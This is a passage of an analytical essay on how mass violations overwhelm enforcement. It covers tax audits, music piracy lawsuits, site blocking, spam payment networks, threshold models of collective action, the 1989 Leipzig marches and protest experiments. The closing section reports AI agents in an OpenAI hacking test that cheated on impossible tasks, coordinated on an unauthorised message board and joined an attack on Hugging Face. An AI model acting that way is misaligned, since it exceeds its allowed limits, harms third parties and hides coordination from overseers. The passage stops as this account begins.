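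Audit revenue fell by $3.5 billion in 2025. If the same ratio applied to that loss, the government would lose another $10 billion or so over the following years, about 0.2 per cent of one year's receipts. But the calculation covers only people who would have been audited and now won't be. Swamping depends on how everyone else reacts if they notice that their neighbours evaded tax without being caught, and the random audits can't measure that.

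### Swamping, erosion or neither?

A lone worker who left her wages off her tax return would almost certainly get a notice from the IRS. So would a million workers who did it together, although the IRS would take much longer to deal with them all. Cuts to audit staff barely affect the comparison of returns with employers' reports. High compliance despite few audits is therefore much less puzzling than it first appears, because for most income the chance of being caught does not depend mainly on the audit rate.

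Enforcement is weak for cash businesses and other income that nobody else reports. A market trader who hid half of his takings would probably get away with it even if every other trader were honest, because nothing on his return would give him away. Misreporting of such income was already high before the latest cuts. With fewer audits, I expect it to rise gradually, roughly in proportion to the deterrence that the IRS has lost, without reaching a tipping point.

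Real swamping is most likely among wealthy people with complicated partnerships and investments. An experienced agent can often find evasion there, but each case takes so long that pursuing one evader makes it less likely that another is caught. These taxpayers also pay advisers who follow audit rates closely, so they should judge their risk more accurately than most people do. So far, though, the official record shows that capacity has fallen, but not that evasion has risen in response.

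To find out, the IRS would have to audit a random sample of returns filed after the cuts and compare the results with those for 2014 to 2016. If evasion had grown by far more than the lost audits could explain, and stayed high after the IRS had rehired its auditors, that would be good evidence of swamping. Revenue agents would have to do these audits, and their number fell from 10,736 to 8,609 in the year to September 2025.

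## Acting against intermediaries in music file-sharing and email spam

American wage earners rarely cheat on their taxes, because their employers report what they earn. The US record industry had no such help from third parties when it first tried to stop people from sharing music online, so it sued file-sharers one at a time. A software company later had far more success against counterfeiters who advertised by spam, because it targeted their bank accounts.

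### One lawsuit for every 3,700 file-sharers

Peer-to-peer networks such as Kazaa let people copy songs directly from one another's computers. On 8 September 2003, record companies belonging to the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sued 261 people for offering songs this way. More than 20 million Americans were using the networks in early 2004. By October 2007 the industry had sued, threatened or settled with at least 30,000 people, according to *RIAA v. The People*, a 2008 critique by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the campaign.

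The industry filed 5,460 lawsuits in 2004, or about one for every 3,700 users. Most defendants settled, and early settlements averaged $3,000, so the expected sanction was about 82 cents per user a year, less than the 99 cents Apple charged for a song. The industry sued only users who let others copy their files, so those users faced a higher risk, but even if only one user in ten did this, their expected sanction was about $8 a year. To deter somebody who valued a year of free music at $100, the industry would have had to sue one user in 30 each year, or more than 600,000 people.

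It could not easily have expanded that far. Investigators could see only the numerical address of an internet connection and needed the internet provider to match it to a name. In December 2003 an appeals court ruled that they had to file a lawsuit before they could demand the name. They also made mistakes. One lawsuit accused a Massachusetts grandmother of downloading rap with a program that did not run on her Macintosh, and another named a West Virginia woman who had died months earlier.

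The industry did not try dynamic concentration either. It began sending settlement letters to students in 2007 and spread about 5,400 of them across 160 universities in a year, an average of about 34 each. Kleiman would presumably have sent them all to a few universities and announced which would be next.

The evidence on deterrence is mixed. In telephone surveys by the Pew Internet and American Life Project, the share of internet users who admitted downloading music fell from 29 per cent in March 2003 to 14 per cent at the end of the year. But the lawsuits had given people a reason to lie, and another survey found that file-sharing rose by 14 per cent between September and November. The average number of people on the networks at any moment reached 8.9 million in June 2005 and 9.35 million in 2007.

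This growth doesn't prove that the lawsuits deterred no one, since the networks might have grown faster without them. *Both Sides Claim Victory In US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2008) reports that even Fred von Lohmann of the Electronic Frontier Foundation was sure they had deterred some people. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) cites a study by Bhattacharjee and others which found that people shared fewer files after the legal threats, but that most of the music remained available. A few uploaders can supply everybody else, so deterring most uploaders may achieve very little.

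In December 2008 the RIAA announced that it would stop suing people in large numbers and ask internet providers to warn their customers instead. The lawsuits had brought bad publicity, newspapers were losing interest in them, and a Sony executive had called them a "money pit".

### Kraakman's gatekeepers

An internet provider is a potential gatekeeper, a third party that can stop other people's violations by refusing to cooperate. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should penalise people who could prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor benefit most from it, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud.

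Kraakman thought such a duty makes sense when direct penalties fail to deter serious misconduct and the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even if wrongdoers try to get around the gatekeeper.

Gatekeepers can avoid swamping. A barrier that let no car stay in Kleiman's parking lot for more than four hours would work as well against 1,000 commuters as against one, and the authority would only have to make sure that somebody maintained it. The developer of an AI model may be able to act as a gatekeeper for all copies of the model. But if a gatekeeper has to investigate each case, as an internet provider does when it receives a complaint about a customer, violations can swamp the gatekeeper instead.

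File-sharing clearly meets Kraakman's conditions about penalties and incentives, because direct penalties had achieved little and a provider loses money when it disconnects a customer. It is less clear whether providers can detect piracy cheaply or stop people from finding another source.

### Takedown notices and warnings

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a website that hosts other people's files can avoid liability by removing infringing copies when the copyright owner sends a notice. The owner has to find the copies, so the host only has to remove them. Danaher and colleagues cite a study by Reimers, which found that e-book sales rose by 15 per cent for titles whose pirated copies a private company had got removed from websites and search results.

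This system is weak because the host has little reason to check whether a notice is correct. It may face a lawsuit if it leaves an infringing file online, but removing a lawful one usually just annoys a customer. In 2008, researchers at the University of Washington found that copyright owners were sending notices based on inconclusive evidence, and that some notices accused printers of downloading films or music.

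Under a 2009 law, France used internet providers to send warnings to subscribers whose connections had been used for piracy. A subscriber would get an email, then a registered letter, and after a third offence might face prosecution. Danaher and others estimated that the law raised digital music sales by about 25 per cent. But McKenzie later studied similar laws in six countries and found no increase in cinema takings.

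Warnings that rely on fear, as the writs in Lima did, may also lose their effect. When Sweden made it easier to take file-sharers to court, music sales rose by 36 per cent for six months, then returned to normal as people saw how weakly the authorities were enforcing the law and lost their fear of it.

### Blocking one site or 53

Britain's High Court ordered internet providers to block access to The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 pirate sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. Each order applied to six providers that together had 98 per cent of the market. The files stayed online, and customers could still use other pirate sites or reach the blocked ones through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

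Danaher and colleagues studied the blocks' effects using a research company's records of the websites that a panel of people visited. The blocks applied to nearly everyone, so the researchers had no unaffected group. They compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users, whose habits the blocks should have disrupted less.

| Sites blocked | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to VPN services | Visits to paid streaming sites |
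|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2012) | Rose | Rose | No lasting change |
| 19 (2013) | Mixed | Rose | Up 8% |
| 53 (2014) | Fell | No clear change | Up 7 to 12% |

The percentages apply to people who had used the blocked sites. Visits to those sites fell by at least 80 per cent after each block, so the 2012 block of the Pirate Bay also did what the court intended, but its users went elsewhere. Danaher and colleagues think that after the larger blocks fewer people knew of another site they trusted, and some found it easier to pay than to look for one.

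They considered whether the blocks had instead made people more afraid of enforcement. In 2013, visits to sites that stored pirated films fell, but visits to peer-to-peer download sites did not, and fear should have reduced both. Some of the blocked sites were directories of links to the stored films, which would explain the difference. If this is right, the blocks made piracy less convenient without making it seem riskier, and growth in the number of pirates would not weaken the blocks.

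The rise in legal streaming is more convincing than the fall in piracy. Heavy users were already visiting other pirate sites slightly less before the 2014 blocks. People selected for unusually heavy use in one period also tend to cut back in the next, with or without blocks. The researchers followed people for only three months after each block, so those who hadn't found new pirate sites by then may have done so later.

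The film industry's trade association gives money to the university centre behind the research. Danaher told TorrentFreak that the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds (*Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*).

Other cases suggest the effect depends on how hard the target is to replace. When German authorities shut Kino.to, a popular directory of links, new directories appeared. The closure of Megaupload, which stored the pirated files themselves, raised digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent.

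### Three banks and most of the spam

Spammers who sell goods need a bank to take their customers' card payments, and banks are much harder to replace than websites. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam. They traced the links to sellers of drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software, then made purchases to find out which banks received the money.

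Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reports that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for the goods advertised in more than 95 per cent of the spam. The figure measures spam rather than sales, so a seller who sent many messages counts heavily even if hardly anyone bought from him.

A spammer could replace a web address for less than a dollar, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to open. Banks also held back part of a risky seller's revenue, which the seller could lose if the bank closed the account. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers refuse certain payments to banks that served spammers. With a few test purchases, the issuers could update their blacklist faster than the sellers could find new banks. Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers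 had recovered from serious setbacks before.

Companies whose products the spammers counterfeited soon tried something similar. They bought an item to identify the seller's account, then complained to Visa, which could fine the bank that held it. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked 40 sales networks by placing orders over two years and found that an account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

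| Where the next order went after an account disappeared | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Nowhere, as all later orders failed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly drove sellers to other banks, and seem to have only slightly increased the number that stopped taking payments altogether. Pirated software was the exception. All later orders failed after 6 of the 16 complaints against software accounts, compared with 4 of the 32 against drug accounts. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with traders' messages. In late 2011, one trader wrote on a Russian-language forum that all the software networks had closed.

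McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of one software company, which went after every network and each new account. A bank that took on one of these sellers could therefore expect trouble almost at once. As in Boston, the threat was credible because the company carried it out every time. Two networks survived by dropping that company's products, which left the company no grounds for complaint.

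Drug sellers faced a less thorough campaign and adapted. Some demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, but this put off customers. One spammer said only about 10 per cent of his orders were going through. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of drug payments with a false description rose from about 10 per cent in 2010 to nearly 70 per cent in mid-2012. In a later USENIX talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, McCoy described firms that now specialised in processing payments for counterfeiters.

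McCoy and colleagues' data include only about 170 complaints, compared with the record industry's 30,000 legal actions. But this approach works only against people who need to get paid, and most file-sharers were giving music away.

### Cutting off people whom no court has convicted

Payment companies can also cut people off without a court ruling that those people broke the law. Boise State Public Radio (2013) reports that card processors justified their action against WikiLeaks, which published leaked government documents, by saying it was breaking the law or encouraging others to. Campaigners have since pressed card companies to drop other sites they object to. One campaigner replied to critics that a company has a right to choose its customers.

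That argument is reasonable for a corner shop, but less so for two card networks that carry most online payments. If a counterfeiter can't find another way to take payments, neither can a lawful business that loses its account by mistake. Van Loo argues in *The New Gatekeepers* that private enforcers can help regulators who are short of resources, but may become unaccountable if the system is badly designed. Britain's blocking orders have an advantage here because a judge decides which sites to block and the providers only carry out the decision.

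### Internet providers after Cox v. Sony

American internet providers now have little legal reason to act against piracy. The leading case concerned Cox Communications, which has about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the record labels sent Cox 163,148 infringement notices, and Cox disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Engadget's *Supreme Court rules ISPs aren't liable for subscribers' music piracy*.

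Unwillingness explains the gatekeeper's behavior better than swamping does. The firm sent about 220 notices a day. If each took ten minutes to check, about seven full-time employees could have dealt with them all. A manager responsible for handling piracy also told his team to "F the DMCA". A small provider, or one with many more notices from other copyright owners, could be overwhelmed and would then be tempted to ignore the notices or obey them without checking.

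The labels sued Cox in 2018, and a jury awarded them $1 billion the following year. An appeals court overturned part of the verdict in 2024 (Music Business Worldwide, *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*). On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it induces the infringement or offers a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough.

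The law professor Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected a test that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, which made a company liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the reasoning. Mass Law Blog quotes her warning that providers no longer face "any realistic probability" of this kind of liability, whatever they know about their users. The Congressional Research Service (2026) expects the ruling to protect online marketplaces and AI companies too.

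In Kraakman's terms, the ruling removes most of the duty meant to make up for a provider's weak incentives. Copyright owners can still sue individual file-sharers, as they began doing in 2003. Congress could restore a general duty to act on notices, or let courts order specific blocks, as British courts do without first finding that the provider did anything wrong.

### Did cheap streaming do most of the work?

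Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by half in the ten years after the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999. By the time of the Cox ruling, the US industry alone was worth $17.7 billion, according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026). The obvious explanation for the recovery is streaming services such as Spotify, which offer almost any song for a monthly fee or free with advertisements.

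In the parking lot example, a cheaper legal option can end swamping. If the pay lot cut its price from $10 to $2, commuters would do better to pay even if all 1,000 were parking illegally, because the expected fine would be $3. One officer would then be enough to stop the illegal parking. A streaming subscription, by contrast, costs far more than the 82 cents a year that a file-sharer could expect to lose, so subscribers must have paid mainly for other reasons, such as convenience.

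Streaming in Britain seems to have grown mostly for reasons other than enforcement. Danaher and colleagues estimate that the 2014 blocks brought in 44,000 to 60,000 extra subscribers, equal to only 2 or 3 per cent of Netflix's growth in Britain that year. People who had rarely or never used the blocked sites also increased their visits to paid streaming sites, from 1.5 to 2.2 a month.

Streaming may explain part of the difference in effect between blocking one site and blocking 19. Netflix arrived in Britain in January 2012, four months before the Pirate Bay block, so the pirates of 2012 had fewer familiar legal services to turn to than those of 2013. This can't be the whole explanation, because the closure of Megaupload, also in January 2012, increased legal film sales. Researchers could separate the effect of streaming from that of the number of sites blocked by comparing similar blocks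 in countries where streaming services arrived at different times.

The case that streaming reduced piracy is stronger for American music, because US courts have not blocked pirate sites on the British scale and the internet provider Cox disconnected almost nobody. But cheap legal alternatives can't explain why sellers of pirated software lost their banks within weeks of the complaints in November 2011, since nothing suggests that genuine software had suddenly become cheaper.

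## The collapse of obedience in East Germany in 1989

Governments depend on police and soldiers, who can refuse to obey. In June 1953 a revolt of about 500,000 East Germans against the communist government was violently suppressed. According to Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, mass demonstrations were unheard of after that until the autumn of 1989. That autumn the crowds in Leipzig grew from about 1,200 to more than 300,000 in nine weeks, and the Berlin Wall opened three days later.

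### A riot that depends on one person

Every commuter in Kleiman's parking lot has the same threshold and will park illegally once 300 others do. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Granovetter asked what happens when thresholds differ.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one person is rioting, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, then the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker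 among them, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

In general, let *F*(*r*) be the share of people whose threshold is *r* or lower. If a share *r* has joined by now, *F*(*r*) will have joined by the next round, and the crowd stops growing when

*F*(*r*) = *r*

Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people riot if the standard deviation is just under 12.2, but nearly everyone does if it is just over. Chance also affects the outcome. If random groups of 100 are drawn from a city whose residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, slightly more than half of the groups will produce one rioter or none.

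Real crowds may be less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. In Granovetter's second crowd, two people have a threshold of 2. If either joins the lone rioter on impulse, the other follows, and then everyone else does.

Granovetter assumed that a riot becomes safer to join as it grows, as happens when rioters outnumber the capacity to punish them. But a person might also wait for others because she dislikes standing out, or because she doubts that a small protest is worth the trouble. So a crowd growing as his model predicts does not prove that enforcement was swamped.

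### Why nobody saw it coming

A government could see a revolution approaching if thresholds were visible. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explained that they are hidden because people who dislike a government often pretend to support it. This pretence, which he called preference falsification, keeps the government's opponents from knowing how numerous they are.

In his model each person has a private preference *x*, which runs from 0 for someone entirely on the government's side to 1 for someone entirely on the opposition's. If he expects a share *S* of the population to support the opposition openly, he will do so too when

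*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

Here *F* is the social reward for siding with the opposition, and *f* is the reward for siding with the government. Each grows with the number of people on that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest about one's views. In the simplest version, where each term equals the number in its brackets, the condition becomes *S* > 1 − *x*. A person with an *x* of 0.8 speaks out if he expects more than a fifth of the population to do so.

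Suppose that everybody's *x* is spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9. The whole country would prefer a change of government, but the thresholds run from 10 to 30 per cent, so nobody speaks out and the government appears to have unanimous support. If some shock led slightly more than an eighth of the population to oppose the government publicly, everyone else would follow.

Kuran's examples include Iran, where the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure 16 months before he fell. In the spring of 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told associates the Shah would survive. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) extended the argument to eastern Europe. In an East German survey in early 1990, about three quarters of respondents said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. German History in Documents and Images' *Survey Results on German Reunification (1951–89)*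 shows that in 1989 only 23 per cent of West Germans expected Germany to reunite in the foreseeable future.

The theory is hard to test because the preferences it relies on become visible only after a government falls. By then, people have a reason to falsify their preferences in the other direction and claim they always opposed the government. The collapse would also have been a surprise if people had really changed their minds in a few weeks. East Germany probably had both hidden opposition and real changes of mind, since confidential surveys had shown young people's attachment to the state falling for several years before 1989.

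### Ten Mondays in Leipzig

Since the early 1980s a small congregation had met on Mondays at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig to pray for peace. On 4 September 1989 about 1,200 people gathered there, with banners calling for an open country with free people, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. Western journalists who were in Leipzig for the trade fair filmed agents of the Stasi, the secret police, tearing the banners down. After the journalists left, the police were less restrained.

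| Monday | Approximate crowd | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | Agents seized banners |
| 11 September | 1,000 | About 100 arrests |
| 18 September | 1,000 or more | A few dozen arrests |
| 25 September | 5,000 to 8,000 | Few arrests |
| 2 October | 10,000 to 20,000 | Riot police with batons and dogs, a few dozen arrests |
| 9 October | 70,000 | About 8,000 men stood ready but did not act |
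| 16 October | 120,000 | None |
| 23 October | 250,000 | None |
| 30 October | 300,000 | None |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 | None |

Nobody counted the crowds exactly, and estimates for the largest ones differ by tens of thousands.

East Germany celebrated its fortieth anniversary on Saturday 7 October, and police beat and arrested protesters in several cities, making about 200 arrests in Leipzig. The day before, a local newspaper had printed a letter in which a militia commander promised to defend socialism "with weapon in hand" if necessary. By Monday the authorities had assembled police, soldiers and factory militiamen in the city, and residents heard that hospitals were stocking up on blood.

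That evening loudspeakers broadcast an appeal for calm by six local figures, among them the conductor Kurt Masur and three Communist Party secretaries. About 70,000 people then set off around the ring road, far more than the police had planned for. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in the district, telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, a senior member of the national leadership, promised to call back. While waiting, Hackenberg ordered his forces to pull back and defend themselves only if attacked. By the time Krenz called back to approve, the march was nearly over.

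Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971, resigned on 18 October. The Wall opened on 9 November. Leipzig's marches shrank but continued until 18 December, and further waves followed over the next two years.

### Safety in numbers, or news about other people?

On 11 September, a person outside the church had roughly a one in ten chance of arrest. On 2 October the chance was at most one in a few hundred. If the 8,000 men on duty on 9 October had made 4,000 arrests, one for every two men, they would still have caught only about one marcher in 17, and the city had nowhere to put that many prisoners. In *Who were ‘the people’?*, Dale quotes a marcher whose memory of walking alone into the crowd fits this account: "I saw police but felt no fear."

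But the steepest growth after September came on the most dangerous night. The crowd at least tripled between 2 and 9 October, although the state had just beaten protesters and was threatening to shoot. If soldiers had killed 350 of the 70,000 marchers, each would have had a one in 200 chance of dying, which is surely worse than a one in ten chance of arrest. People who decided by personal risk alone should have stayed at home, unless they were confident that the soldiers would not shoot.

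Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) offers another explanation, based on 42 Monday demonstrations in five waves between 1989 and 1991. In an information cascade, people learn from what others do, and their own actions then inform more people. Lohmann argues that the marches publicly revealed how bad the government was, which each citizen had known only in part.

A woman in Leipzig, a city of about half a million, might know that officials have treated her badly but not whether her experience is typical. If one person in five shares it, and one in ten of those would march, she should expect a crowd of 10,000. If four in five share it, she should expect 40,000. When 70,000 turn up, she can be fairly sure that she is not an exception. She learns much more from seeing ordinary neighbours march than from seeing known dissidents, who would march under any government.

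This account fits the way the marches ended. Lohmann found that they faded gradually as they revealed less new information. Marching was almost free of risk by then, so swamping alone doesn't explain why people stopped. But a simpler explanation is that the marchers had got much of what they wanted.

The best survey of participants gives swamping little support. Karl-Dieter Opp and Christiane Gern questioned a representative sample of Leipzig residents in the autumn of 1990 for *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation* (1993). Of the incentives they measured, including fear of punishment, only political discontent combined with a belief in one's own influence clearly predicted who had marched. The role of perceived influence also contradicts Kuran's model, in which people know that one person's voice changes nothing and act for the sake of reputation and honesty.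 But people who had helped to bring down a government a year earlier may have remembered themselves as braver and more influential than they had felt at the time. Comparing residents with one another can also miss a fall in risk that affected them all.

Friends seem to have mattered more than organisations. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (Opp, Voss and Gern, 1995) reports that no group organised the gathering of 9 October, and Dale, in *East Germany 1989*, cites the same researchers' finding that opposition groups did very little to bring other people out. In Granovetter's model, friends can change a person's decision to join. Someone who will join when half of a crowd of 100 is taking part would stay out if only 48 were. But if 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd are among the 48, and he counts each friend twice, he sees participation as 52.5 per cent and joins.

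Falling risk and news from earlier marches cannot explain how the demonstrations began, because on 4 September there was no crowd to hide in and no recent turnout to learn from. Some other change had affected the whole country at once.

### Moscow, Hungary and the officials in Leipzig

The revolt of 1953 is the best evidence that Soviet policy was decisive. It involved about seven times as many people as the march of 9 October, though across the whole country, and Soviet tanks crushed it. In 1989 more than 300,000 Soviet troops were still stationed in East Germany, but Mikhail Gorbachev kept them in their barracks. On this view, East Germany had always depended largely on Soviet troops to punish a mass revolt, and it lost that capacity when Gorbachev withheld them. The crowds discovered the loss but did not cause it.

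Soviet restraint was probably necessary for the collapse, but it can't explain the timing, because Gorbachev had been signalling it for more than a year before the Leipzig marches. East Germany also had large forces of its own. Nor could anyone be sure that Soviet restraint would last. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran suggests that if events had moved more slowly, Soviet hardliners might have had time to remove Gorbachev and send in the army, so the speed of the cascade may have protected it.

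Emigration explains the timing better. Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans on 11 September, and 15,000 crossed, according to In Your Pocket's *The Peaceful Revolution of 1989*, a travel guide. The historian Gale Stokes, in *What do you think led to the unrest in East Germany?*, calls these departures very important in starting the unrest. Every East German learned on the same evening that thousands of people were unhappy enough to abandon their homes and that the government couldn't stop them. In this respect the first protests were a case of correlated violation. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* names emigration and mass demonstrations as the two key causes of the collapse.

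Emigration could also have prevented a revolution. The people most willing to leave were often also the most willing to protest, and removing a few people with low thresholds can stop a cascade, as Granovetter's example shows. East Germany had expelled dissidents to the West for years. In 1989 enough discontented people remained for a revolution, and some of them chanted "We're staying here".

The remaining account credits a few officials. Hackenberg had the men and weapons to stop the march, and three party secretaries had publicly signed an appeal for dialogue. If he had ordered his forces to stop it, historians might now use Leipzig as an example of how terror works. This is a strong argument about 9 October, but the crowd also mattered. Hackenberg's forces had prepared for a smaller march and could not disperse 70,000 people without gunfire. There were more marchers than they could arrest,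 so he had to choose between a massacre and doing nothing.

### When soldiers obey

China's leaders faced the same choice four months earlier and decided to shoot. Around a million people filled the centre of Beijing in mid-May 1989. After the government declared martial law on 20 May, residents blocked the roads and the first troops withdrew. On the night of 3 June the army returned with tanks and live ammunition and killed at least several hundred people, possibly thousands. East Germany's parliament publicly approved of the crackdown, so the Leipzig marchers knew that their own leaders supported it.

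The comparison shows that enforcement capacity in an uprising is the number of enforcers who obey multiplied by the number of protesters each can stop. A policeman making arrests can deal with one or two people in an evening, while a soldier willing to fire into a crowd can scatter hundreds. A government facing too many protesters to arrest can therefore still have ample capacity to kill, provided that its soldiers carry out the order.

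Soldiers can also disobey together. Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing. Few other commanders followed him, and a court martial sent him to prison for five years. If most of the generals had refused, nobody could have arrested them. An officer considering disobedience thus has his own threshold, and a large crowd may lower it, because firing on 70,000 neighbours is harder to justify than arresting 100 troublemakers.

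This makes a government less stable than the parking lot. Tipping is less likely if the capacity to punish grows with violations, and more likely if it shrinks because enforcers desert. If capacity falls by one per cent for every one per cent increase in protesters, violation feeds on itself once *e*, the elasticity of violation to risk, exceeds 0.5 rather than 1.

On 9 November, a party spokesman mistakenly announced that East Germans could travel to the West immediately, and thousands went to the crossing points at the Berlin Wall. *The Fall of the Wall* (Major, 2014) describes how the border guard Harald Jäger ignored his orders and opened the gate to a huge, unruly crowd.

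The outcomes of more recent uprisings also depended on whether soldiers obeyed. After Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, hundreds of thousands of people protested. Soldiers killed more than 700 people in about ten weeks, most units stayed loyal, and the mass marches dwindled as some of the protesters took up arms. In Bangladesh, the United Nations human rights office estimates that as many as 1,400 people died in about three weeks in the summer of 2024, most of them shot by the security forces. The killing brought out larger crowds. The army then declined to fire on people defying a curfew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country on 5 August.

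### Students who heard that others would march

All these models assume that people become more willing to protest when they expect more others to join. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out that researchers usually study movements after they have succeeded, when it is too late to ask people what they had expected. They tested the assumption before the 1 July 2016 march in Hong Kong, an annual protest against Chinese Communist Party rule.

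A week before the march, researchers asked students at one university whether they planned to go and what share of the other participants in the study would say yes. In fact, 17 per cent said yes. The day before the march, the researchers gave this figure to a random two thirds of the students. Among those told, students who had guessed too low now expected more people to go, and those who had guessed too high expected fewer. Two weeks after the march, 1,234 students reported whether they had gone.

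| Student's guess | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 marched (3.5%) | 8 of 585 marched (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 marched (0.9%) | 18 of 248 marched (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people planned to march than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. On average, expecting turnout to be one percentage point higher reduced a student's own chance of marching by about half a percentage point. The effect is statistically significant in the whole sample, but its size is uncertain because only 37 students marched.

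Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons. A student who thinks a march will be big enough without her can leave the effort and risk to others. A small march may also be a better way to show commitment. Students also thought a larger protest was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown, which is the reason relevant to swamping. They could have believed this without expecting each marcher to be in more danger. If a protest ten times larger is twice as likely to end in a crackdown, and the police can injure only a fixed number of people, each marcher's risk falls by four fifths, though students may not have made that calculation.

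Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, argue that the experiment's results could fit the opposite conclusion. The experiment paid students whose guess came within two points of the actual turnout, which rewards naming the most likely turnout rather than the average of all the turnouts they thought possible. A student might think 14 per cent most likely but expect 27 per cent on average because she also thinks a very large turnout is possible. Hearing "17 per cent" would raise her reported guess but lower her average expectation. If she then stayed at home, she would be behaving as the threshold models predict. They estimate that more than a third of the students may have changed their average expectations in the opposite direction to their reported guesses.

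The objection is a good one for students who guessed too low, but much weaker for those who guessed too high. If beliefs follow a curve of the shape in Canen and Chakraborty's example, a student whose most likely figure is above 17 per cent also has an average above 17 per cent, so the news should have lowered both. Yet the effect was larger in this group, and it contradicted the threshold models.

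Later experiments in Germany have given mixed results. *Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) studied 1,510 potential climate protesters in the four largest cities and found an effect like the one in Hong Kong. Each extra point of expected turnout reduced participation by 0.67 points. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022), supporters of rival demonstrations received either a high or a low official forecast of turnout. The high forecast for their own side made right-wing supporters less willing to go and left-wing supporters more willing. The researchers attribute the difference to social motives, since the left-wing supporters had closer ties to their movement and enjoyed its protests more.

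None of these experiments took place where a lone marcher could expect prison, as one could in Leipzig on 11 September. Hong Kong in 2016 still protected the right to demonstrate, and the march was one of many. Cantoni and colleagues think people may be more inclined to join a growing crowd when a single confrontation will either topple a dictator or destroy the movement.

The students were also hearing about strangers. In another experiment, reported in *Persistent Political Engagement* (2020), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues offered randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect payment to attend one protest, and varied how many of each student's classmates received the same offer. Students who received the offer were more likely to protest again a year later, but only if enough of their classmates had received it too. Their political views had not changed.

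## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were among about 1,200 agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent was a separate instance, or running copy, of a model that could use a computer to carry out a task. Unlike the marchers in Leipzig, who could only guess what their neighbours would do, the agents could read one another's plans on an unauthorised message board.

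Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as theirs.

### A test with impossible tasks

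The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw isn't serious enough. OpenAI found 198 tasks, or 22 per cent of the total, that none of its models had ever solved.

From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone and without internet access. Many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some found the message board this way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to use the board.

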